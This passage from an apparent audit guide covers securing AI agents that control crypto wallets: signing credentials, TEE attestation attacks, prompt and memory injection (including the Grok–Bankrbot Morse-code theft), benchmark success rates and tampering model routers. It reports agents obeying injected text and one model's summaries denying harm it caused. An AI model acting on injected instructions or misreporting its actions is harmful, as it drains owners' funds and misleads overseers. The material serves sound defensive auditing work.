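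The invoice company believes that its caps apply to every transaction. To test this, the auditor builds a payment of 6,000 USDC, which the policy engine would refuse, and uses the credential to send it straight to the signing service from a different machine. The auditor gives the payment a sequence number that the wallet has already used, so that the Ethereum network will reject the signed transaction if it leaks.

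The service returns a valid signature, which shows that it neither applies the $5,000 cap nor checks which machine is calling. The caps apply only to requests that pass through the policy engine, and an attacker would find the credential on the engine's server. Anyone who can log in to that server or read its backups can therefore empty the wallet without stealing the private key, which is as well protected as the company believed.

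Replacing the credential and keeping the new one out of the backups would close the known leak. Restricting the signing service to requests from the policy engine's server would also prevent anyone from using a stolen copy elsewhere. Both changes take little work and the company should make them at once, but someone who takes over that server could still sign anything.

A stronger fix is to put the limits where the credential can't be used to bypass them. The signing service could enforce them if it receives the whole transaction and not just a hash. Alternatively, the company could move the money to a smart-contract wallet and give the agent a session key. Algithami sees wallets converging on a mixture of the two, with simple, firm limits in the wallet's code and a protected off-chain signer for rules that need more context. For a wallet that pays ten known suppliers, the simple limits would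 provide most of the protection.

Unlike a key, a credential can be revoked by its owner, and the service can log each use. A thief can use a copied key without leaving any record on the company's systems. These advantages of a credential depend on somebody reading the logs and knowing how to revoke it.

### Generation, rotation and revocation

How a key was created affects who might have a copy. If an employee generated it on a laptop and then imported it into the cloud service, the laptop and its backups may still hold a copy that the service can't protect. The auditor looks for the service's own record of whether it generated or imported the key. For a split key, the auditor checks whether the parties created their shares jointly. If one party made the whole key and then divided it, that party could have kept a copy.

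Rotation means replacing a key on schedule or after a suspected leak. This is awkward for an ordinary Ethereum wallet because a new key means a new address, so the company has to send all its USDC and ETH there and set up its allowances again. For the invoice agent, this has a helpful side effect, because the exchange's unlimited allowance would apply only to the old, empty wallet.

A smart-contract wallet can change its authorized signer and keep its address. Parties that share a split key can also refresh their shares without changing the address. Refreshing makes a single stolen share useless, but it doesn't help if the thief already has enough old shares to sign.

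Since 2025, an ordinary Ethereum account has also been able to use contract code and accept session keys. Its original private key can still sign anything, so the auditor has to examine that key as carefully as before.

To check revocation, the auditor asks the company to cancel a test credential, then keeps requesting signatures until the service refuses, and records how long that took. The people who would cancel credentials in an emergency should carry out the test. Cancelling a session key usually requires a transaction from the wallet's owner, so the owner's key has to be available and somebody has to pay the network fee.

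Revoking a credential doesn't cancel signatures that the service has already produced. An attacker might have collected signed transactions with future sequence numbers, or a signed message that grants a USDC allowance, to use later. After a suspected theft, the company should therefore revoke the credential and also move the money to an address with a new key.

### What remote attestation proves

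If a supplier keeps the key in a TEE, the owner can't inspect the hardware. Remote attestation, in which the processor signs a statement about the software that started in the protected area, is a partial substitute. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes how attestation works in AMD's SEV-SNP, which is meant to protect a whole virtual machine from the server that hosts it.

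As the virtual machine starts, it requests a report from a separate security processor on the chip. The report contains the machine's configuration, a measurement of its initial memory and the chip's firmware versions. The security processor signs the report, and the owner verifies the signature through a certificate chain that ends with AMD. A wallet provider can use the report to release the private key only to a machine whose measurement matches the approved signing program.

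A valid attestation report is evidence that a particular program started on a genuine chip with particular firmware. To judge the program itself, someone has to read its code and confirm that the code produces the reported measurement. The measurement covers only the program's initial state, so it doesn't show whether an attacker changed the program later. An attested signer with no rule about recipients would sign an injected payment of $4,900 just as it would a legitimate one.

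Attestation doesn't establish where the machine is, either. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could silently divert the connection, so that the user checked a legitimate server but encrypted data for a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. For a wallet, the diverted data could be the private key.

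### Physical attacks and the vendors' replies

Since 2025, several groups have broken TEEs with an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces two of these attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, to the way current server chips encrypt memory. These chips always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, which lets an attacker recognise repeated data or exploit two addresses that map to the same memory location.

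Battering RAM, published in September 2025 by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, describes an interposer that cost less than €50 and worked against both Intel and AMD servers. KU Leuven says that someone with access to the motherboard, such as a maintenance worker, could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

The TEE.fail attack followed a month later and works on the newer DDR5 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes building the equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, where earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel machines considered fully up to date, and could then sign a false report for a program running with no protection. On recent AMD chips, they extracted keys from inside a protected virtual machine for ECDSA, the type of signature that ordinary Ethereum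 accounts use.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that required $159 in parts and one brief visit to the server. The researchers' circuit board makes the memory discard selected writes, so the processor keeps using old data that still decrypts correctly. On Intel's TDX, a technology similar to SEV-SNP, they could start their own virtual machine, overwrite its measurement with that of a trusted program and obtain a valid attestation report. A wallet provider that released keys based on such a report would give them to the attacker.

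SecurityWeek reported that after Battering RAM, Intel and AMD both said attacks requiring physical access were outside their products' threat model. Intel declined to issue an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, but suggested an integrity-checking mode on some newer chips as extra protection against that type of attack. Intel kept its position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. Both companies also placed DDRop outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. DDRop's forged measurement works even with Intel's stronger integrity mode switched on.

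The vendors' position is consistent, but many developers who build on their chips promise more protection than the chips provide. Chuang and colleagues point out that blockchain projects often use TEEs to avoid trusting whoever operates the machine, and let anyone join a network with a machine that passes attestation. An operator who joins this way has the server at home and has plenty of time to open it. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in a guarded data centre are harder to attack, because someone has to install the interposer by hand.

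An auditor should ask whose building the machine is in, and whether the system releases keys to any genuine chip or only to those on an approved list. Chuang and colleagues recommend location checks and lists of approved processors, and say several blockchain projects are adopting them. Intel says platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying those machines' certificates.

### Attacks that need no visit

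Guarding the building doesn't stop an operator from attacking the TEE through software. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (January 2026) describes an attack that could recover an RSA private key from a protected virtual machine using one faulty signature. Ethereum transactions don't use RSA, but the attacker could also run code inside the machine. AMD released updates for most of the affected chips in 2025.

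In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a software attack that interferes with the set-up of AMD's memory protection while the server starts. The host can then read protected memory or forge reports. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports a 100% success rate and says that AMD issued firmware updates. In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described another software attack that also corrupts memory routing and can forge reports.

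An owner should be able to tell from the firmware version in the attestation report whether the server has the vendor's fixes, but Shen and Qin found a way to forge a report for any firmware version on EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of server chips with SEV-SNP. AMD derives each version's signing key by repeatedly hashing a secret root value, with fewer rounds for newer versions. Old firmware can't compute a newer version's key because the hash can't be reversed, but someone with the root value can compute every version's key. Shen and Qin extracted that value using only software.

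The attack requires full control of the host and the ability to rewrite its firmware, which an ordinary intruder on the agent's software wouldn't have. A dishonest operator could have both, so an attestation report from a Milan server is poor evidence that the operator hasn't tampered with the system. The auditor should record the processor generation and the oldest firmware that the system accepts, and should not accept attestation as a substitute for a spending limit. A TEE still makes it much harder for an outsider who has broken into the agent's software to copy the key, which is the more likely threat for many companies.

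### Custody and delegation

On 9 March 2026, Consensys, the company behind the MetaMask wallet, sent NIST, the US standards agency, comments on securing AI agents. It asked NIST to treat agents with unrestricted custody of a key differently in its guidance from agents that act through revocable delegations with limits set by policy, arguing that the two carry fundamentally different risks.

The distinction matters because an owner who delegates through a session key keeps the main key elsewhere and can cancel the agent's permission without moving the money. If somebody copies a plain key from the agent's host, the owner cannot cancel its access this way. Mao and colleagues do not separate the two cases. They describe OpenClaw as an example of the agent as wallet holder, a category in which they include both direct control of private keys and delegated signing authority.

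Consensys also has a commercial interest, because its Delegation Toolkit produces the kind of permission it recommends. Its categories work well for clear cases, but not for every case. A session key with no limit on amounts can be revoked, but a thief could empty the wallet before anyone noticed. An agent with full custody of a wallet that holds $300 can lose at most $300. Consensys itself warns that one compromised agent with broad delegated authority could set off cascading failures in seconds.

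The invoice agent fits neither category. It has no custody of the key, and the company can revoke the API credential at any time, so a questionnaire covering only custody would put it in the safer group. But no limits on its permission would hold if someone stole the credential. Consensys's wording covers this case if the reader asks what enforces the policy in "policy-bounded" once an attacker controls the agent's host.

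An auditor can record separately who can revoke the permission, what enforces its limits, and how much money those limits allow. If the invoice company moved to a smart-contract wallet with a properly limited session key, those limits would also apply to an attacker on the agent's host. The auditor would then need to examine the key that owns the new wallet in the same way, starting with where it came from and who has a copy.

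## Tracing prompt injection from untrusted text to a transaction

A thief who can't get the invoice agent's signing credential can still try to make the agent use it by sending text that leads the model to request a payment. The auditor reads the code and settings around the model to find out which transactions such text could cause. The auditor also has to run repeated trials to measure how often the text works, because a model can refuse an instruction once and follow it the next time.

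### From each channel to each action

Programmers use taint analysis to look for similar flaws in ordinary software. They mark all data from outsiders as tainted, then follow it through the program to see whether it can reach a dangerous operation without a check. For an agent, the auditor begins by listing the channels, which are the places where an outsider can write something that the model may later read.

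| Channel | Who can write to it | Where to look in the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages and social media replies | Any user of the service | Whatever staff paste into their instructions |
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | Subject lines, sender names, body text, attachments and their file names |
| Web pages | The page's owner and anyone who can comment on it | Pages behind links in an invoice |
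| Token names | Anyone who pays the fee to create a token | Tokens that strangers have sent to the wallet |
| Governance posts, where token holders discuss proposals | Any member of the forum | The exchange's forum, if the agent reads it |
| Tool outputs | Whoever runs the tool or supplies its data | Prices and error messages from the node service |
| Other agents' replies | Anyone who can write to the other agent | A supplier's automatic billing assistant |
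| Stored memory | Anyone whose text the agent saves | Notes about suppliers |

Token names are a source of untrusted text that is easy to miss. A token's creator chooses its name and can send the token to any wallet without the owner's consent, so an agent that lists its own holdings may read text that a stranger wrote.

Next, the auditor lists every action that moves money or grants authority, including transfers, swaps, allowances and signed messages that grant allowances. The list also includes actions that change what the agent will do later, such as adding a supplier, saving a note or starting a password reset.

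The auditor then follows each channel to each action and marks every place where ordinary code could stop the data, noting what that code compares. "The policy engine checks the payment" is too vague, because the engine may compare the amount with a cap without checking the recipient. A system prompt instruction to ignore commands in emails doesn't count as ordinary code, and neither does a second model that screens for attacks. The auditor records these separately because they may make attacks succeed less often.

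If no code checks an action requested through a channel, the auditor can report that without devising a clever attack. x402warden's *Coinbase AgentKit Prompt Injection* (2026) describes such a path in AgentKit, Coinbase's software for connecting models to wallets. The path runs from a user's message, through the model, to a transfer of ETH, with no built-in confirmation step. The same design exposed unlimited token allowances and commands on remote servers. In February 2026 the researcher used the path to send 0.00005 ETH on a test network. According to the disclosure, Coinbase validated the finding, rated it medium severity and paid $2,000, though the researcher thought the rating was too low.

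The demonstration is mainly evidence of a missing control, since the code would have executed the same request whichever model produced it. An auditor can infer little from it about how often an instruction hidden in an email would work on a current model, because the demonstration put its instruction directly in the user's message and used GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model.

### Following the invoice email

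Suppose an attacker emails the company an invoice with an instruction hidden in the PDF. The company hasn't mentioned any check on incoming email, and the signing service doesn't enforce spending rules, so the policy engine is the only ordinary code that might refuse the resulting request.

| What the email could make the agent request | Ordinary code in the way | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
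| A USDC payment to a new address | The caps of $5,000 each and $20,000 per day | $20,000 per day, unless the engine also checks recipients |
| An ETH payment | The same caps | Part of the same daily total |
| A swap at a bad price | The same caps | Part of the value of each swap |
| A USDC allowance for the attacker | Unknown | Up to 200,000 USDC |
| A false note about a supplier's address | None known | Later payments to that supplier |

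The auditor should also check where the recipient's address comes from. If the model copies it from the invoice, an attacker's address can pass unchanged from the PDF into the calldata. In a safer design, the model can only name a supplier, and ordinary code looks up the address in a list that staff maintain. An injected email could still cause a payment to the wrong supplier or for the wrong amount, but the attacker couldn't direct money to an unlisted address without also changing the list.

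Some systems apply the same idea more generally by labelling data with its origin and refusing sensitive actions that depend on untrusted data. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt publicly reported agent failures as offline tests and ran five current models on them. With defences of this kind, none of 141 sessions caused harm. Of 62 sessions with attacks rewritten to get around the defences, 3 caused harm.

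### The Grok and Bankrbot theft

A theft in May 2026 shows why an audit has to treat another agent's replies as untrusted text. Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers people's posts on the social network X. Bankrbot is an agent that carries out cryptocurrency transfers and trades requested in ordinary language. Its platform, Bankr, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and had created one for Grok's.

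CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) reconstructs the theft from posts and blockchain records.

1. Grok's wallet held a Bankr Club Membership NFT, a unique token that gave the wallet wider transfer rights on Bankr.
2. The attacker posted a message containing Morse code.
3. Grok translated it in a public reply, which now contained a plain instruction to send tokens and a tag that brought it to Bankrbot's attention.
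4. Bankrbot treated the reply as a command and sent 3 billion DRB, a token on the Base blockchain, to the attacker.

Grok treated a stranger's text as something to translate, and Bankrbot treated Grok's reply as an order from the wallet's owner. Checking the sender wouldn't have helped, because the reply did come from Grok's account. Bankrbot could not detect that a stranger had chosen the words. The attacker deleted the original post, so its exact wording is uncertain.

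Accounts differ on how the membership token got into the wallet. According to CryptoSlate, it was already there when the attacker found it. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* say the attacker sent it. If they are right, a stranger could expand the wallet's permissions by sending it a token. The list of actions in a trace should therefore include anything that changes the agent's permissions, even if it looks like an ordinary incoming transfer.

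Bankr's developer, known as 0xDeployer, said an earlier version of the agent ignored all replies from Grok so that one model couldn't pass an injection to another. The team lost this block when it rewrote the agent, and has since added a stronger one. CryptoSlate notes that Bankr's documentation describes lists of permitted recipients and a read-only mode, either of which could have limited the damage if it had been active on this wallet. An auditor should keep a test for every such block and rerun it after each rewrite.

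It's also unclear who controlled the wallet. Bankr said whoever controlled the X account controlled the wallet, and that Bankr held no keys. An AI-agent specialist quoted in Cryptoast's *Plus de 200 000 dollars volés à une IA* said Bankr had operational control. An authority map should show that, in practice, anyone who could get Grok to write a suitable sentence could move the tokens.

### The size of the loss

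Published figures for the theft range from $150,000 to $210,000. BeInCrypto gives roughly $150,000 and about $174,000, CryptoSlate gives $155,000 to $200,000, the AI Incident Database gives about $200,000, and Cryptoast gives about $210,000. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), a short AI-generated summary, contains two different ranges.

All the accounts describe the same 3 billion tokens and differ only in the price used, from $0.00005 to $0.00007 per token. The attacker sold quickly and the price fell, so the valuation depends on when it was made. An audit report that cites a loss like this should give the number of tokens and the time and source of the price.

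According to 0xDeployer, 80% of the funds came back, and the token's community would discuss the rest. At the $174,000 valuation, the missing 20% would be about $35,000. 24tv.ua's *Хакери обдурили Grok за допомогою абетки Морзе* reports that the money was returned as ETH and USDC, not as the original tokens. Other victims can't count on a similar recovery, because the attacker offered to return the money only after people had obtained his personal details, according to a group representing DRB holders.

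### The later breach of 14 Bankr wallets

On 19 May Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets, and it promised to repay all losses. The cause of the incident is disputed, though some reports treated it as a repeat of the Grok theft.

Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, attributed the breach to an attack on the trust between Grok and Bankrbot. The Merkle (2026) reproduces his post, which takes this explanation from a reply by the Bankrbot account. That account posts both company announcements and the agent's replies, so a language model may have written the explanation. The Merkle also reports that the attacker used Morse code, which seems to be a detail from the earlier theft.

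Other evidence suggests that the attacker had the wallets' private keys. According to Bitcoinist (2026), one victim, Austen Allred, told followers that nobody else seemed to have logged into his Bankr account, and he suspected that the attacker had reached the keys some other way. Bankr told victims to create new wallets on a clean device and check for malware, which is the usual advice after a key theft. QuillAudits' *The Quill Sentinel May 2026* (2026) lists Bankr among that month's losses to compromised keys. A reply from Grok's account would normally command only Grok's own wallet, so an injection through Grok would need another flaw to reach 14 other wallets.

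The amount lost is also uncertain. The Merkle puts it at $170,000 or more, while Bitcoinist says nobody had confirmed a total and that three addresses linked to the attacker held $440,000, which may include money from elsewhere. Bankr's logs could help settle the cause, because they should show a request to the agent just before each transfer if commands were injected, whereas a thief with copied keys could have signed without sending the agent anything. Until somebody publishes such evidence, an auditor shouldn't cite the 14 wallets as a case of prompt injection.

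### Planting a false memory

An attacker can also plant hostile text days or weeks before the theft. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) studies this in ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade and use social media. The paper divides a model's context into the user's prompts, outside data, fixed background knowledge and the history of past interactions. Ordinary prompt injection alters the prompts or outside data during the task, while memory injection alters the history, so the attacker's text returns later as part of the agent's own history.

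The researchers began with an ordinary prompt injection. They connected an ElizaOS agent to an X account and a wallet, then replied to one of the agent's posts with a request for 0.001 ETH. The agent paid, first on a test network and then on the main Ethereum network with real money. ElizaOS's safeguards kept the private key from the model, but the model could still call the tool that used the key.

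One defence was to put markers around text from X and tell the model to treat everything inside them as data. This stopped the original attack but failed when the owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel, apparently because the new request resembled something the agent had already done. An invoice agent would have many genuine transfers in its history, so the defence might fail there too.

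The researchers planted a false memory by sending the agent a Discord message that contained an invented past exchange, formatted like ElizaOS's own records, and ended with a harmless question. The agent answered the question and saved the whole message. All the agent's channels shared one memory, so when a user on X later asked for a transfer, the agent sent test ETH to the attacker's address. In a separate test, the researchers wrote a false instruction directly into the memory database, an attack that requires a break-in or a careless permission setting.

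If the invoice agent saves notes, the attacker's email only has to get it to save a false note about where to pay a supplier. The email doesn't need to ask for money. The theft would happen when the supplier sends a real invoice, and anyone who checked that invoice would find nothing wrong with it.

### Success rates and defences

Patlan and colleagues then built a benchmark of 135 multi-step cryptocurrency tasks with 564 attacks, covering transfers, trading, and votes or NFTs. They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each attack placed the same core text in either a tool's output or the agent's retrieved memory. The tool-output version also had a persuasive wrapper that addressed the model by name.

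The researchers tried an ordinary system prompt, one that warned about harmful instructions, and one that required the user's confirmation before any transaction. All three marked retrieved text as data. The table pools the published results across the three groups of tasks and gives the success rate for injected tool output first and for planted memory second.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Security warning | Confirmation required |
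|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% / 93% | 58% / 92% | 18% / 62% |
| GPT-4o | 74% / 95% | 29% / 77% | 5% / 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% / 78% | 13% / 64% | 13% / 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2% / 75% | 1% / 51% | 1% / 40% |

Planted memories worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet between 40% and 75% of the time, but hostile tool outputs almost never did, so an audit that tested only tool outputs would have missed the weakness. The benchmark inserted the false memories directly. An outsider would first have to get the text saved to memory, so a complete attack would succeed less often.

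The confirmation prompt reduced both kinds of attack, but it also stopped much of the legitimate work. With no attack present, GPT-4o completed 122 of the 135 tasks under the ordinary prompt and only 25 under the confirmation prompt, so part of the apparent security probably came from the agent doing very little.

Training worked better than prompting. The researchers trained another model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, on about 5,200 examples, some of which contained planted memories. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model became slightly better at ordinary tasks. But the test included only 121 attacks, all against single-step tasks and of the same general kind as those in the training data, so a different kind of attack might succeed more often.

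The paper also discusses a fixed list of permitted recipients but describes it as impractical for users who often pay new addresses. That objection is weak for a company with ten known suppliers. The list would still restrict payments if the model failed completely, provided the attacker couldn't edit it.

### Results from newer models

Companies have since replaced all four of those models with stronger ones. Wang and colleagues tested five models in use in 2026. In tests where the model read untrusted instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in none of 138 sessions. Two versions of GPT-5.6 caused harm in 7% and 9% of sessions, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 22% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 28%. Twelve of the tests copied published attacks on real products, and these attacks succeeded in only 2 of 180 sessions across the five models.

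The researchers also rebuilt the transfer that Grok relayed. None of the five models repeated it in the main runs, but Llama-3.1-8B, an older and much weaker model, did. A newer model might therefore have prevented the Grok theft, but the block would still have been missing.

It is easier for a model to resist published attacks than to resist an attacker who is looking for a new one. In the study by Kurakin and colleagues, the adaptive attack sometimes succeeded even against Gemini 4 Argon. A model that rarely follows injected instructions may still act on planted memories, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, so an auditor should test memory separately on whatever model the company uses.

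An agent that does well in prompt injection tests may still cause harm through ordinary mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that all five models caused harm more often in tests with no attacker (20% to 31% of sessions) than in tests of untrusted instructions. Of the 72 incidents in their catalogue that caused harm in practice, 62 involved no attacker.

### Running the trials

The auditor runs the tests on a copy of the whole system with worthless test tokens. For the invoice agent, the trials should cover each channel and each action from the trace, and vary the wording, language, encoding and position of the injected text. Some trials should follow several genuine payments, because a defence in ElizaOS failed after such a history. The auditor should run each version repeatedly with the model's normal settings.

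Every hostile email also needs a matched control, which is the same invoice with neutral text of equal length in place of the injected instruction. If the agent pays the wrong address in both cases, the injection isn't the cause. Wang and colleagues built controls like this, and their models caused harm in at most 1% of control sessions.

Code should determine the outcome from the test blockchain, the saved notes and the signer's log, not from the agent's summary. In the same study, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

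An attack may also fail because the test is faulty. In the tests that copied published attacks, the injected text reached the model in only 108 of 166 logged sessions. The auditor should separately count trials in which the model never read the injected text, because they provide no evidence about the model. The auditor should also separate out empty replies from a provider's safety filter, which Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned in 30 of the study's tests. To check that a test could succeed, the researchers ran it on a model told to follow every instruction it read. This check flagged 44 of the 51 tests in which none of the five main models had caused harm. Each flag was a reason to read the transcripts before crediting the models with resisting the attack.

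Some testers must be free to adapt their attacks. They should know the defences, see why each attempt failed and try again. Wang and colleagues measured how much adapting helps against checks on tools, such as spending caps and lists of permitted actions. With these checks on, their original attacks and hazards caused harm in 26 of 730 sessions (about 4%), while variants designed to get around the checks caused harm in 98 of 352 (28%). The two rates don't cover exactly the same cases, because the researchers wrote variants for only some of the tests, but the gap is large. The auditor should report how long the adaptive testers worked and what they knew.

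Trials also need to extend across sessions. The auditor sends the hostile email, lets the agent finish, restarts it and later submits a genuine invoice. In another version, the attack is split across several emails, each of which looks harmless on its own. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, notes that the fragments can collect in database rows and shared files as well as in an agent's memory. He tested detectors on attacks that were visible only by comparing several sessions. Two detectors caught these attacks at about half the rate they caught easier ones, even though one of the two could read the full log of incoming messages. He used 54 scenarios of each type and one family of models, so the exact drop may not carry over to other systems. A company that relies on a detector should have it tested on cross-session attacks.

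For each channel, the auditor should report how often the model requested a harmful action and how often the wallet signed it. If the policy engine refused every request, the wallet would have signed nothing even if the model had followed the instructions in every email. The company would then depend entirely on the engine, and would want to know that before changing the engine's rules.

### What 300 clean trials establish

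If the auditor sends the invoice agent 300 hostile emails and none causes a harmful payment, the true success rate could still be above zero. If each email succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%.

```
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%
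```

If the true injection success rate were above 1%, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 trials would be below 5%. When no trial succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this upper bound on the rate. The bound is about 10% for 30 trials with no successes, and one success in 300 trials raises it from 1% to about 1.6%.

Even a 1% success rate matters because an attacker can send many emails at almost no cost. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 100 emails succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't rule out a risk this high. To bring the upper bound for 100 emails down to 5%, the auditor would need about 5,840 trials without a success.

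The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the auditor used ten wordings and repeated each 30 times, the 300 results might contain much less information than they seem to. If each wording either always works or always fails, the auditor has in effect tested only ten attacks, and the upper bound is 26%. In tests by Wang and colleagues, differences between scenarios explained 75% of the variation in harm and differences between models explained 2%, which suggests that this is a serious concern. Once the auditor has repeated each wording a few times, a new wording usually adds more information than another repeat. The report should give the number of distinct attacks beside the number of trials.

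Even a correctly calculated upper bound on the attack success rate applies only to attacks like those in the test. The calculation assumes that future emails are random draws from the same collection as the test emails, but an attacker chooses what to send and can keep using whatever works. In the transfer tests by Patlan and colleagues, injected tool outputs failed against Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all 150 trials across the three system prompts, which would give an upper bound of about 2%. The same core text succeeded in 73 of 150 trials when it was planted in memory. More trials with tool outputs would have lowered the bound without revealing this weakness.

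The auditor should therefore report the 1% with the channels, wordings and model version tested, and shouldn't multiply it by the wallet's balance to estimate expected loss. The company should set its spending limits assuming that some injected email will eventually succeed.

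## Checking the software between the model and the signer

Suppose a supplier sends the invoice agent a genuine bill for 3,200 USDC, and the model requests the right amount for the right address. The company can still pay a thief, because other software handles the request before it reaches the signer and could replace the address. Testing the agent with hostile emails wouldn't reveal this, since the model has made no mistake.

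The invoice agent's request passes through a router and a tool connector, which gets blockchain data from an outside node service. Some agents also use add-ons called skills, or a library that makes payments automatically.

| Software | What it sees | What it can alter | What would reveal a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model router | Every prompt and response | The action the model proposed | The provider's own record of its response |
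| Tool connector | The proposed action | Any field of the transaction | The request compared with the transaction |
| Skill | Whatever the agent's software can read | The model's instructions, and files on the machine | File hashes and a record of network connections |
| Blockchain data provider | The wallet's addresses and queries | The balances, prices and token details it reports | The same query sent to an independent node |
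| Payment library | The seller's price and recipient | The payment it submits for signature | The seller's terms compared with the signed payment |

### The model router

The company's software connects to the router as if the router were the model's provider. The connection is encrypted only as far as the router, which opens a second connection to the provider. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on securing routers, explains that the whole exchange is in plain text at the router, and that the agent can't tell whether it has received the provider's exact response or a substitute.

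*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) contrasts this with prompt injection, which is an attempt to influence the model's output. A router can change a harmless response after the model produces it, so a model that resists injection gives no protection against such changes.

For *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026), Liu, Shou and colleagues looked for routers that do this. The researchers came from two University of California campuses and two companies, Fuzzland and World Liberty Financial, according to *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), a commentary on the study. They bought access to 28 routers from shops on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

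*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes how researchers tested routers. For each router, they ran a programming agent in an isolated environment, executed every tool call that came back and watched the results. A tool call is a model's structured request for software to do something, like the invoice agent's order to pay. The researchers counted a router as injecting code only if it rewrote a call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled. They also sent monitored credentials through the routers to see whether anyone used them.

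| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Led to use of a planted credential for AWS, Amazon's cloud service | 0 | 17 |
| Took ETH using a planted private key | 0 | 1 |

The stolen ETH was worth less than $50. Two of the free routers that injected code tried to avoid detection by waiting for certain conditions. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests, so an auditor who sent 30 test invoices through it would have found nothing wrong. The other injected code only when the agent was running commands without human approval on Rust or Go projects.

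### What the router figures do not cover

Nine routers out of 428 is 2.1%, but that isn't an estimate for routers in general, because the researchers sampled a market in cheap, resold access to models, mostly through Chinese-language sites. Resellers in this market get their discounts by abusing free trials and sometimes by using stolen credit cards, according to an investigation summarised by Willison (2026). A seller who does that may also be more willing to tamper with a customer's traffic.

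The study did not test well-known services such as OpenRouter, or routers that companies run privately, so it gives no rate for them. Its figure for paid routers is also very imprecise. Even if the sample had been random, finding one bad router out of 28 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%.

The 17 cases of credential use are harder to interpret than the injected code. *The Cost of Proxies* points out that a request can pass through several routers in a row, and any of them could have leaked the credential. The customer chooses only the first and can't see the rest. The count of nine, however, may be too low, because other routers could have had triggers that the tests never set off.

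A follow-up experiment showed that an honest router can expose its customers by sending their traffic through a poorly secured relay. The researchers set up such relays as decoys, and other people's routers began using them. The decoys received 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, containing 99 credentials. In 401 of the sessions, the agent was running commands without human approval. The invoice agent also pays without approval for each payment, so a router could rewrite a request without anyone having a chance to notice.

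Well-known router software can be insecure too. In March 2026 attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source router that companies can run themselves. The code had access to every request and response on affected systems, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. Crosley also describes a later LiteLLM flaw that let any authenticated user make the router send its provider keys to a destination the user chose. A company that runs its own router doesn't have to trust an outside operator, but it has to install updates itself.

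### Defences against a hostile router

The simplest defence is to connect directly to the model's provider. If the invented company uses only one model, the auditor should ask why it needs a router.

If the company keeps the router, it needs to check what the router returns. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that blocked commands that used unlisted domains or software packages. According to Crosley, it stopped every injected sample in a synthetic test and blocked 1% of harmless commands. An attacker who knew about the filter got past it every time, for example by hosting the malicious code on a permitted domain. A list of permitted payment addresses should be harder to get around, because an attacker can often upload a file to a popular website but can't collect money sent to a supplier's address.

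If providers signed each response, including the tool call, the customer's software could detect changes by checking the signature before acting. The router study found no major provider that offered this. Signing wouldn't stop a router from copying secrets from the prompts it receives.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running the router inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), so that customers can verify its program through remote attestation. This would make tampering harder for an ordinary operator, but it has the same weaknesses as a TEE that holds a key. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that detection alone can't solve the problem and that any defence must also suit the interests of users, routers and providers. Those interests may explain why signed responses remain a proposal, since most of the benefit would go to people who buy access through someone else.

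### The tool connector

The connector turns the model's request into a transaction, so it can change any field, including the recipient, the amount and the function called. The calldata for an allowance has the same layout as that for a token transfer, except that it starts with 095ea7b3 instead of a9059cbb. A check that read only the address and amount would accept an allowance of 3,200 USDC as a payment.

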